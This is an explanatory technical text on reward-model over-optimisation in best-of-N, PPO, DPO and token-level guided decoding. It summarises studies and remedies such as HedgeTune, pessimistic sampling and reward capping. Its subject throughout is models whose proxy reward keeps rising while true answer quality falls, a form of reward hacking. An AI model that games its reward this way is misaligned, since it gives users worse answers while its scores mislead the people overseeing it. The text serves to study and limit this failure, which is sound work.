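Measuring over-optimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" standard in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They used 90% of these pairs to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

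The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average trend closely. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

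The experiment therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. Gao and colleagues note that it leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want. The proxy and gold models also share an architecture, so they may share some errors. If human preferences were the standard, the decline could begin earlier.

### How far does best-of-N move?

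Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives this divergence. Rank all the base model's possible answers by proxy reward, and let u be the share of them that a given answer outranks. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, high values are more likely, with a density of N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

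KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the best of N answers.

| N | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 128 | 3.86 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Once N is large, doubling it adds about 0.7 nats. The formula assumes no two answers have the same score and no single answer has a sizeable probability. If either assumption fails, the formula gives an upper bound. In the three-answer example from the start, it gives 1.40 nats for best-of-10, while the actual value is 1.24. For real text, where any particular long answer is very unlikely, the bound should usually be close.

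### The two curves

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold reward, measured as a gain over the base model:

Best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive, and their values depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-N curve, a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how quickly the harm builds up.

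The slope of the best-of-N curve is a − 2b · d. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). At twice that distance, or four times the KL, the gain is back to zero and the answers are no better than the base model's. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| KL (nats) | d | Approximate N | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
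| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 |

Best-of-6 achieves three quarters of the maximum gain. Raising N further over-optimises the reward model only slowly, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues warn that it probably doesn't hold for very small changes.

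The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well when tested up to N = 60,000. This makes the fit more convincing than if the formula had been chosen after seeing all the data. However, the formula describes averages over many prompts, and its coefficients have to be measured again for each new setup.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the harm built up more slowly. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

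Gao and colleagues also tried a 6-billion-parameter base model. Its answers were better before optimisation and improved less with it, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's. For weak-to-strong guidance, this suggests that a stronger base model neither protects against a weak reward model's errors nor exploits them sooner, though the evidence is limited because they tested only two base-model sizes.

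### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same gain, and more KL to cause the same harm. Best-of-N chooses among the base model's answers, so it stays close to that model. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

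KL is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. A model that replaced common words with rarer synonyms could move far from the base model with little change in quality, while a small, targeted change could alter its behaviour completely. A KL limit that works for PPO may be wrong for ARGS or GenARM. Gao and colleagues didn't test token-level guidance, although they mention GeDi, an earlier method of that kind, for future work.

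Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the proxy reward at a given KL went up, but the gold reward didn't. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would. This can still prevent harm by keeping the model from passing the KL at which gold reward peaks. They caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's clipping rule also slows the growth in KL, even without an explicit penalty.

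### DPO rises and falls too

DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise, but its answers can get worse in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with other functions of the same log-ratios. For each method, they tried seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

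With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. When the penalty was weak, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. IPO deteriorated least, with little or no over-optimisation in the largest model. Rafailov and colleagues found similar patterns with a Gemma 2 model and on HH-RLHF.

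Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so these results can't show that DPO follows the reinforcement-learning curve rather than the best-of-N curve.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the preference data don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the base model gives the first two equal probability. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another has the opposite preference, and nobody compares the third with either. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model keeps the first two equally likely, whether it gives each of them 50% or gives nearly all the probability to the third.

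GenARM's loss has the same weakness. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

For DPO and SLiC, the usual training statistics, loss and accuracy on preference pairs, were only weakly related to the win rate. IPO's accuracy seemed to track the win rate only because larger models did better on both. Penalising length didn't remove the decline in win rate, so a bias towards long answers wasn't the only cause. Developers therefore need to evaluate the generated answers to find out when training has gone too far.

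### How much can best-of-N lose?

A reward model's average error is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on the base model's own answers. They also define a coverage number, C, which is large when the base model rarely writes the desired answers. If a perfect method would always return an answer that the base model writes 10% of the time, C is 10.

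For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of that perfect method by at most about

C/N + ε · √N

once N is large enough relative to C. The first term falls with N because a good answer is more likely to be among the drafts. The second rises because a badly overrated one is too. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 the first has shrunk to 0.001, but the second has grown to 1, the entire range of the reward.

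Huang and colleagues also prove that for any N, there are cases in which best-of-N loses about ε · √N, so the second term isn't an artefact of a loose proof. For example, an error of 0.01 could come from one answer in 10,000 that the reward model overrates by a full point. Best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such answer, and would then probably return it.

These are worst cases. If the reward model's error were never more than 0.01 on any answer, best-of-N would lose at most 0.02 compared with picking the truly best of the same N drafts, however large N is. The harm depends on whether the errors are concentrated in rare, high-scoring answers, and you can't tell that from an average over ordinary answers.

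Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing it tenfold requires about 32 times less error. Huang and colleagues show that a different sampling rule can do better. They also found that when a general-purpose reward model chose the answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

### When is a decline inevitable?

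Khalaf and colleagues study when best-of-N must eventually get worse. They rank the possible answers by proxy reward and consider how the true reward changes along the ranking. As N grows, the chosen answer moves towards the top. On average it outranks N/(N + 1) of all answers, which is 94% at N = 16 and 99.9% at N = 1,000. If the answers at the very top have lower true reward than those just below them, best-of-N must get worse once N is large enough.

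Under their theorem, the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, however it varies along the ranking. It would therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

This claim is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 30th and 50th percentiles of the reward model's ranking and between the 90th and 95th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.2500 at N = 1, 0.2525 at N = 2, 0.2121 at N = 5 and 0.2590 at N = 14, and then falls towards zero. An operator who stopped at the first dip would miss the higher peak. The claim holds if the true reward rises to a single peak along the ranking and then falls.

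Neither version makes over-optimisation inevitable for every reward model. If the top-scoring answers are the best ones, a larger N is safe. The decline may also start at an N far beyond what anyone would use. Khalaf and colleagues ran experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models, using a larger one as the gold standard, and found that the true reward peaked and then fell in some runs. They use the theory to choose N or the guidance strength, which requires some answers with known true rewards.

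### How much KL do the preference data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but didn't find a simple formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. With K for the KL budget and M for the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the base model can still improve the answers while K is below log M. Once K exceeds log M, the preference data become the limiting factor, and increasing the KL divergence brings no more improvement.

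The theory imagines a large pool of possible answers. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the base model's choices are unrelated to reward. Under these assumptions, no method can gain more than

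σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K part limits how much a shift of K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward. The M part comes from counting answers, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of n normal draws is typically no more than σ · √(2 log n) above average.

If p were 1%, 300,000 comparisons would support a KL budget of about 8.7 nats, and 3 million would support about 11.0. Best-of-N's KL grows with log N, so the largest useful N rises roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

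The theorem limits how much answers can improve, but it doesn't predict that they get worse with further optimisation. It also assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers provides no information about any other answer. This is unrealistic, since real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers. The number p partly accounts for this generalisation, but nobody can measure p directly.

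The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each proxy, the researchers increased N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts.

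For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The law also held with an approximation to the tilted distribution in place of best-of-N.

The exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, practically the same as with the square root. But the square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. With noisy labels, which are more realistic, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%.

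Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts could help less.

Either way, returns diminish quickly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) grows by about 40%, and another 40% would take roughly 60 billion comparisons. The main fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they only indirectly support the advice to let the KL budget grow with log M.

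## Where does over-optimisation appear in token-by-token guidance?

Raising λ too far in guided decoding can cause over-optimisation, which can also occur with PPO and best-of-N. Too high a λ can also cause over-steering, in which the text degenerates, for example into gibberish, and even the proxy reward falls.

The proxy reward can fall under ARGS, even though the reward model helps choose the tokens, because ARGS relies on the scores of unfinished answers. It kept rising in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but PPO and best-of-N optimise the scores of finished answers. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 30% and token B 70%, and the reward model scores the text one point higher after A than after B. Finished answers that begin with A score 1, and those that begin with B score 3. ARGS-greedy picks B if λ is below 0.85 and A if it is above, so stronger guidance lowers the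 final score from 3 to 1.

Over-steering of this kind happens because the reward model's score for a partial answer poorly predicts its score for the finished answer. The same reward model can also be prone to over-optimisation, which happens because its score for the finished answer is a poor measure of that answer's quality.

### When the proxy reward falls

When Khanov and colleagues increased λ in their experiments with LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell. This was over-steering because the proxy reward itself fell. Coherence stayed close to that of greedy decoding at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 but deteriorated when λ became too large. They suggest that a high λ favours short-term rewards at the expense of the answer as a whole, as in the example above.

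Over-optimisation may have set in at a lower λ, but GPT-4 judged the replies only at λ = 1.5, which was chosen for its high average reward. If the true reward peaks at a lower λ than the proxy reward does, choosing λ by the proxy reward will overshoot the best value.

The gibberish that Xu and colleagues got from ARGS on AlpacaEval also looks like over-steering, although they don't report the reward it received. It tended to appear as answers got longer, and they suspect that the reward model's scores for unfinished text are inaccurate, especially in long answers. They lowered λ to 0.4, the largest value that avoided gibberish. But fluent answers can still be over-optimised, so a lower λ might have given ARGS better results in their comparison with GenARM.

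Repetition, such as the run of compliments in the ARGS reply about winter gloves, is harder to classify. It was over-optimisation if the reward model's score rose with each compliment, and over-steering if the score fell as the list went on. Telling them apart would require the score after each sentence. Some of the repetition may come from greedy decoding, since the unguided reply about Christmas lights was repetitive too.

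The proxy reward can fall even when λ is low. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes a case in which Controlled Decoding failed at almost any guidance strength with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. The researchers trained the value function on ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts, but the average reward on new prompts dropped noticeably even at low λ. With a different reward model, the best λ gained only 0.06 points, and doubling the training data didn't help. ARGS worked much better with the same base model, raising the average reward on HH-RLHF from −0.24 to 1.87. The value function had probably failed to learn which unfinished answers would turn out well. If so, lowering λ would reduce the damage but not make the guidance useful.

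### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* also has the clearest evidence of over-optimisation in ARGS. The researchers used ARGS-greedy to guide Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on 1,000 HH-RLHF test prompts at λ = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GPT-4 compared the guided replies with the unguided model's for 300 of the prompts.

ARGS showed no over-optimisation at λ = 0.5. At higher guidance strengths, the average reward went up, but the unguided reply beat the ARGS reply on more than 60% of the 300 prompts, too many to be due to chance.

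The useful range of λ was therefore narrow. For their main experiments, the researchers chose the strength that performed best before either failure set in. On the same dataset, that strength raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.23. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this 0.47-point gain means people would prefer the guided reply 62% of the time, assuming the reward model is right.

GPT-4 had preferred ARGS to greedy decoding with LLaMA-7B at λ = 1.5, which is within the range tested here. However, λ values from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the reward models may use different scales. Qwen3-8B had also been through much more post-training than LLaMA-7B, so guidance had less room to improve its output and could do more damage to it.

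The end-of-answer marker that this version of ARGS adds to each unfinished text before scoring it may have contributed. It makes the reward model score every fragment as if the reply ended there, which could favour tokens that make the text look complete immediately over tokens that lead to a better reply later.

GPT-4's judgements could also be at fault, since they too only approximate what people want. But there is separate evidence that this reward model's scores are idiosyncratic. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, then ranked them with the reward model that had guided it and with another public one, UltraRM. The two rankings differed on the order of 40% of the pairs and had the same top answer for only 20% of the prompts, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Both reward models were trained on preference data, so much of what separates a good answer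 from the best one in either ranking must be specific to that model. Strong guidance amplifies these idiosyncrasies along with the preferences that most people share.

### Why longer answers are riskier

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ E[ KL( π(next token | h) ‖ π₀(next token | h) ) ]

The sum runs over the positions in the answer, so small changes at each token add up. E averages over the texts h that the steered model might have written by each position.

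Suppose the base model considers two tokens equally likely, and the reward model scores one 0.43 points higher. At λ = 1.5 and a temperature of 1, ARGS-stochastic would pick that token 66% of the time instead of 50%, which is a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from the base model. The table shows the total KL if every token in an answer shifts by this amount, and the N at which best-of-N would have the same KL.

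| Answer length | Total KL (nats) | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 500 tokens | 25 | 200 billion |
| 1,000 tokens | 50 | 10²² |

(This calculation only makes sense for methods that sample. Greedy decoding puts all its probability on one answer, so its KL from the base model is large even at λ = 0.)

With exact guidance, the total would not keep growing. The exact correction multiplies the base probability of each token v by

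e^(λ V_λ(h + v)) / e^(λ V_λ(h))

Over a whole answer, each denominator cancels the numerator from the step before, which leaves only e^(λ (r(x, y) − V_λ(x))). If all rewards lie within a range of B points, the KL can't exceed λB, however long the answer is. With a range of 5 points and λ = 1.5, the limit would be 7.5 nats. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* proves a similar bound for the tilted distribution.

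ARGS's scores for unfinished answers generally don't cancel. For example, a reward model might give a higher score to any text that ends in a compliment. ARGS would then favour compliments throughout the answer, moving further from the base model each time, even if repeating them didn't raise the finished answer's score.

This suggests using a lower λ for longer answers. When the shifts are small, the KL at each token grows with the square of λ. Keeping the total KL constant as the length increases from 128 to 1,000 tokens would therefore mean dividing λ by 2.8, from 1.5 to 0.54. Xu and colleagues found a fairly close value, 0.4, by trial and error, but they used a different reward model, so the match may be a coincidence.

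An answer with a low total can still be unsafe. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to combine, and the base model starts its answer with "Yes" only 5% of the time. Guidance that always produces "Yes" adds just 3 nats at that token, but the answer could be dangerous.

### GenARM at high guidance strength

GenARM's token reward, log π_r, can fall without limit, so the reward model can effectively veto a token.

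For example, suppose the next word should be an unusual surname. The base model gives it a probability of 98% and gives a more common surname 2%. The reward model is smaller, and its training data hardly included the unusual name, so it gives that name 0.1% and the common one 50%. The probability of the wrong name is then 31% at λ = 0.5, 91% at λ = 1 and 99.98% at λ = 2. At λ = 1.5, ARGS's reward model would have to score the wrong name 2.6 points higher than the right one to make them equally likely. GenARM's reward model can have the same effect just by giving the right name a low probability.

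As λ grows, the base model's probabilities have less influence on which token GenARM picks. In the limit, GenARM always picks the token to which the reward model assigns the highest probability, unless the base model gives that token a probability of exactly zero. GenARM has no shortlist to prevent this. The whole answer then comes from greedy decoding of the reward model, and the larger model's knowledge is lost.

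GenARM is less likely than ARGS to break down into gibberish, because its reward model is a language model and should usually write fluently. Its proxy reward may also not reveal over-optimisation. At any point in an answer, raising λ can only increase the average reward of the next token, because it moves probability towards tokens with a higher π_r. The total reward will probably keep rising too, even when the answers get worse.

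Xu and colleagues tested GenARM with separate coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness. At the highest harmlessness coefficient, which corresponds to a guidance strength of 500 on the scale of an ordinary reward model, GenARM still performed about as well as PPO. However, raising one coefficient meant lowering the other, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stronger guidance.

*TARo* varied the balance between the base model and the reward model using a mixing weight α, which is 0 for the base model alone, 0.5 for equal weights and 1 for the reward model alone. If the weights apply to logits, λ equals α / (1 − α), so equal weights mean λ = 1 and α = 0.8 means λ = 4. The researchers trained the reward models on individual steps of maths solutions, then tested GenARM on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and on AlpacaEval.

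| Base model | Method | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Base model alone | 32.0% | 17.3% |
| | GenARM, λ = 1 | 49.2% | 10.8% |
| | Reward model alone | 47.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Base model alone | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| | GenARM, λ = 1 | 56.4% | 18.9% |
| | Reward model alone | 24.2% | 4.5% |

With Llama, guidance greatly improved the maths but made the general answers worse. GenARM scored only two points higher in maths than the reward model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So most of the improvement may come from letting a model that is better at maths write more of the answer. With Qwen, guidance made the general answers much worse and may have made the maths slightly worse too. The Qwen reward model has only half a billion parameters, and the researchers suspect that GenARM doesn't help when the reward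 model is much weaker than the base model.

The best value of α varied considerably between tasks and model families, and it also seems to vary within an answer. Llama scored 49.6% on MATH500 when the small network that sets α did so for every token, but only 33.2% when it set one value per prompt. On AlpacaEval, one value per prompt did slightly better. With a similar network for Qwen, the reward model had the most influence on words that organise a solution, such as "Step" and "compute", and the least on words from the problem, such as "students" and "houses".

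The losses on AlpacaEval arise when guidance applies a reward model trained on maths to general prompts, which is a risk for any service that receives mixed requests. They aren't over-optimisation in the strict sense, because the reward model was never meant to represent the quality of general answers.

No published test of GenARM appears to track both its own reward and an independent measure of quality as λ changes. LLMdoctor uses the same rule, and Shen and colleagues chose its λ by win rate against DPO, but a win rate alone can't distinguish over-optimisation from over-steering. It therefore isn't known at what strength GenARM begins to over-optimise when its reward model suits the task.

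### Finding the problem before users do

Any over-optimisation from RLHF is in the model's weights, but developers can look for it before release by generating answers to thousands of prompts and asking people to compare them with the base model's. Users then get the model the developers tested, although unusual prompts may still reveal faults the tests missed.

Guided decoding leaves much more to test. An operator who offers five guidance strengths, three reward models and two base models has 30 combinations to check, on both short and long answers. The results for Qwen3-8B and GenARM suggest that a λ that works well in one combination can do harm in another. If users can also mix several rewards in any proportion, the operator can test only a sample of the possible settings.

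The operator can, however, lower λ immediately. This helps only if someone notices that the answers have got worse. Users will soon complain about gibberish, but over-optimised answers can be fluent. An operator who monitors only the average reward will then think the answers are improving.

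## How can over-optimisation be limited at decoding time?

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to lower λ in guided decoding or N in best-of-N. But the reward model's scores don't show where the true reward peaks, so an operator can't use them to decide how far to lower either setting. Some methods try to find that peak, while others try to limit the harm from a badly chosen setting. Most of the experiments involved choosing among complete answers rather than guiding each token, and none used GenARM.

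| Remedy | Decoding method in the experiments | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on answers of known quality (HedgeTune) | Best-of-N and variants | A larger reward model |
| Pessimistic sampling | Choosing among complete answers | Known correct answers |
| Capping the reward | ARGS | GPT-4 |
| Calibrated ensemble (SLOP) | Choosing among complete answers, or one-token answers | Known correct answers |
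| Guiding only at uncertain tokens (GGRO) | Its own mix of token and segment guidance | Gemini 2.5 Pro and known correct answers |

### Finding the peak with scored answers

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which chooses the setting using a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true one. For best-of-N, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes a large set of answers, and the reward model scores them.
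2. A more trustworthy source scores the same answers. This could be a stronger reward model or an AI judge that costs too much for everyday use.
3. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a percentile.
4. It finds the N at which the average true reward of the chosen answer stops rising.

The last step doesn't require sampling new answers, because each answer's percentile determines how likely best-of-N is to return it. Raising N slightly makes answers below the percentile e^(−1/N) less likely to be returned and answers above it more likely. This percentile is about 90% at N = 10 and 99% at N = 100. The true reward stops rising when the reward lost from answers below the percentile equals the reward gained from answers above it.

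For example, suppose an answer's true reward equals its percentile, except that the top 5% of answers have a true reward of zero. The average true reward of best-of-N is then 0.95^(N+1) · N/(N+1).

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

HedgeTune would choose N = 4. However, it searches for a point where the slope is zero and assumes there is at most one. As the earlier counterexample showed, the true reward can have two peaks with a dip between them, so the search could stop at the lower peak or in the dip. It would be safer to calculate the average at every N and choose the N with the highest, which needs the same scores and very little computation.

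The calibration happens only once, but it needs enough answers near the top of the ranking. Whether best-of-100 is safe depends largely on the top 1% of answers, and a sample of 1,000 contains only ten. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 scored answers for each prompt in their main experiment, far more than people could reasonably judge. If only preference data are available, they suggest an ordinary search over settings.

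A controlled test used 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt and a proxy that was misleading only at the top of its range. When the proxy misjudged the top 5%, soft best-of-N, which picks among the N answers at random with weights e^(λr), gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards, with a well-chosen λ. The main experiment used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. HedgeTune found the peak in runs where the true reward rose and then fell. In runs where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model. The same large reward model labelled the training pairs and supplied the true scores, so these results don't show how well the tuning works with a noisy judge.

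Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets N for each prompt to one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ. If the reward is an answer's percentile, the resulting output distribution is never more than 0.007 nats further from the base model than the tilted distribution with the same average reward. Ordinary best-of-N is already within about 0.02 nats, so the improvement is small. The main benefit is that μ can take any positive value, whereas N must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson still over-optimises when μ is too high, and in the experiments its true reward rose and fell much like that of best-of-N.

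HedgeTune's shortcut doesn't work for ARGS or GenARM because each strength λ produces different text, so an operator would have to generate and judge new answers for each one. Testing five strengths on 300 prompts would require 1,500 judgements, which is affordable with an AI judge.

### Pessimism about rare answers

Huang and colleagues change the distribution that the sampling aims for. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability rises. They replace it with a chi-squared penalty, which grows in proportion to the factor itself. This makes it expensive to turn a very rare answer into a common one, and rare answers are where a high score is least trustworthy. The best distribution under the new penalty is

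π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max(0, λ · (r(x, y) − c))

where c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight of an answer now rises in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially, and answers below the cut-off get no weight at all. The method, inference-time pessimism, samples from this distribution approximately:

1. The base model writes N answers, and the reward model scores them.
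2. The method finds the c at which the average weight of these answers is one.
3. It goes through the answers in random order and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. It returns the first answer that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns another draw from the base model (in the experiments, the best-of-N answer).

The table compares the exact tilted distribution with the exact pessimistic one for the earlier example of rare errors, in which the reward model gave one answer in 1,000 a score of 10 regardless of its quality.

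| λ | Misjudged answers, tilted | True reward, tilted | Misjudged answers, pessimistic | True reward, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.07 | 1% | 0.81 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 9% | 1.70 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 76% | 0.73 |

Increasing N doesn't change these figures, because λ determines the target and N only affects how closely the method approximates it. At λ = 10, the method accepts about one draft in 90, so a limit of 10,000 drafts gives practically the same results as a limit of 1,000. In best-of-N, N controls both the amount of computation and how strongly the method optimises for the reward model's score, so extra samples can do harm.

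Pessimistic sampling still requires choosing λ, as the last row shows, and it doesn't always give the best result. In this example, best-of-100 reaches an average true reward of 2.27, while pessimistic sampling gets no higher than about 1.8. But with pessimistic sampling, answer quality doesn't collapse as N increases.

Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, the method falls short of a perfect one by at most

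ε · √C + C/λ + λ · ε²

where ε and C are the reward model's error and the coverage number from the earlier bound on best-of-N. The proof assumes that rewards have a known range and that N is large enough for the chosen λ. With λ = √C/ε, the three terms are equal and the loss shrinks in proportion to ε, compared with ε^(2/3) for best-of-N at its ideal N. But nobody knows ε or C for a real prompt, so in practice an operator has to tune λ. The guarantee is also a floor under performance. If the method starts out above that floor, quality can still decline as N grows.

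The experiments measured accuracy on maths and science questions, a measure that doesn't depend on a reward model. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

| Reward model | Pessimistic sampling | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +5.6% | +4.1% |
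| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +12.4% | +13.1% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N gave worse answers than using no reward model. The other differences are small, and on two further benchmarks the margins of error were too wide to tell which method was better. The comparison is also biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best λ for each task but kept N at 8,192. A smaller N might have removed much of the gap. They suspect that pessimism would help more on tasks with finer distinctions than right and wrong, such as judging whole proofs.

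ARGS could use the same straight-line weights in place of e^(λr) for its shortlist of tokens, and finding the cut-off for ten candidates would take almost no time. But the guarantee would no longer hold for the whole answer, because it limits how much a single reweighting can raise an answer's probability, and ARGS would reweight every token, so the increases would multiply. If every token in a 128-token answer became 10% more likely, the answer would become about 200,000 times more likely.

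### Capping the reward

The simplest remedy, and the one with the most direct evidence for ARGS, is to cap the reward, so that any candidate scoring above the cap gets the cap instead. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tests this on the Qwen3-8B setup in which uncapped ARGS made replies worse at high λ. With a cap of 2, scores of 1, 2.5 and 4 become 1, 2 and 2. The first token is still at a disadvantage, but only the base model's probabilities now distinguish the other two.

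The researchers tried caps of 5 and 2, and both lowered the average reward. But at higher guidance strengths, GPT-4, acting as an independent judge, rated replies from capped ARGS as good as or better than unguided ones more often than it did replies from uncapped ARGS. With the cap of 2, they found no over-optimisation even at these higher strengths.

The cap is based on the KL limit described earlier, which holds for the score of a complete answer, but this version of ARGS caps the score at every token. Even if the scores at each step spanned only two points, the limit at λ = 1.5 would be 3 nats per token, or 384 nats over 128 tokens, which is practically no limit.

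A likelier explanation is that the cap turns guidance off once the text scores high enough. Unguided Qwen3-8B replies already averaged 2.76 with this reward model. Whenever all ten candidates score above the cap of 2, they get the same reward, and ARGS picks the token it would have picked without guidance. If this explanation is right, the best cap depends on the reward model's scale and on how well the base model scores, and an operator would have to set it again after changing either model.

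Capping the reward also hides differences between good answers. On a dataset of Reddit questions, plain capping raised the average reward of ARGS only from 3.26 to 3.29 and lowered that of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as with no guidance. The researchers therefore ask which reward, limited to a range from 0 to B, would produce the highest average score on the original reward model. They prove that the best choice gives B to answers whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. For each prompt, the threshold must equal the average original reward of the answers produced using this new reward.

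In the three-answer example from the start, with λ = 1 and B = 2, the threshold is 1.08. Only answer C, with a reward of 2, is above it. Giving C a reward of 2 and the others 0 raises the average from 1.06 to 1.08. In practice, the researchers replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve,

B · σ(α · (r − m))

where m is the threshold and α sets the steepness. For ARGS, they work out m anew at each token from the ten candidates, weighted by their base probabilities. This adds about 0.03 seconds to a 14-second reply.

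The proof assumes the original reward model is correct, so the threshold can't distinguish a good answer from an overrated one. Any protection against over-optimisation has to come from the limit B. The results are still encouraging. In four experiments, GPT-4 rated the shaped version at least as highly as plain ARGS on 59% to 75% of 300 prompts. In the HH-RLHF experiment with Qwen3-8B, a second reward model also scored the shaped version's replies slightly higher, at −4.52 compared with −4.58 for plain ARGS.

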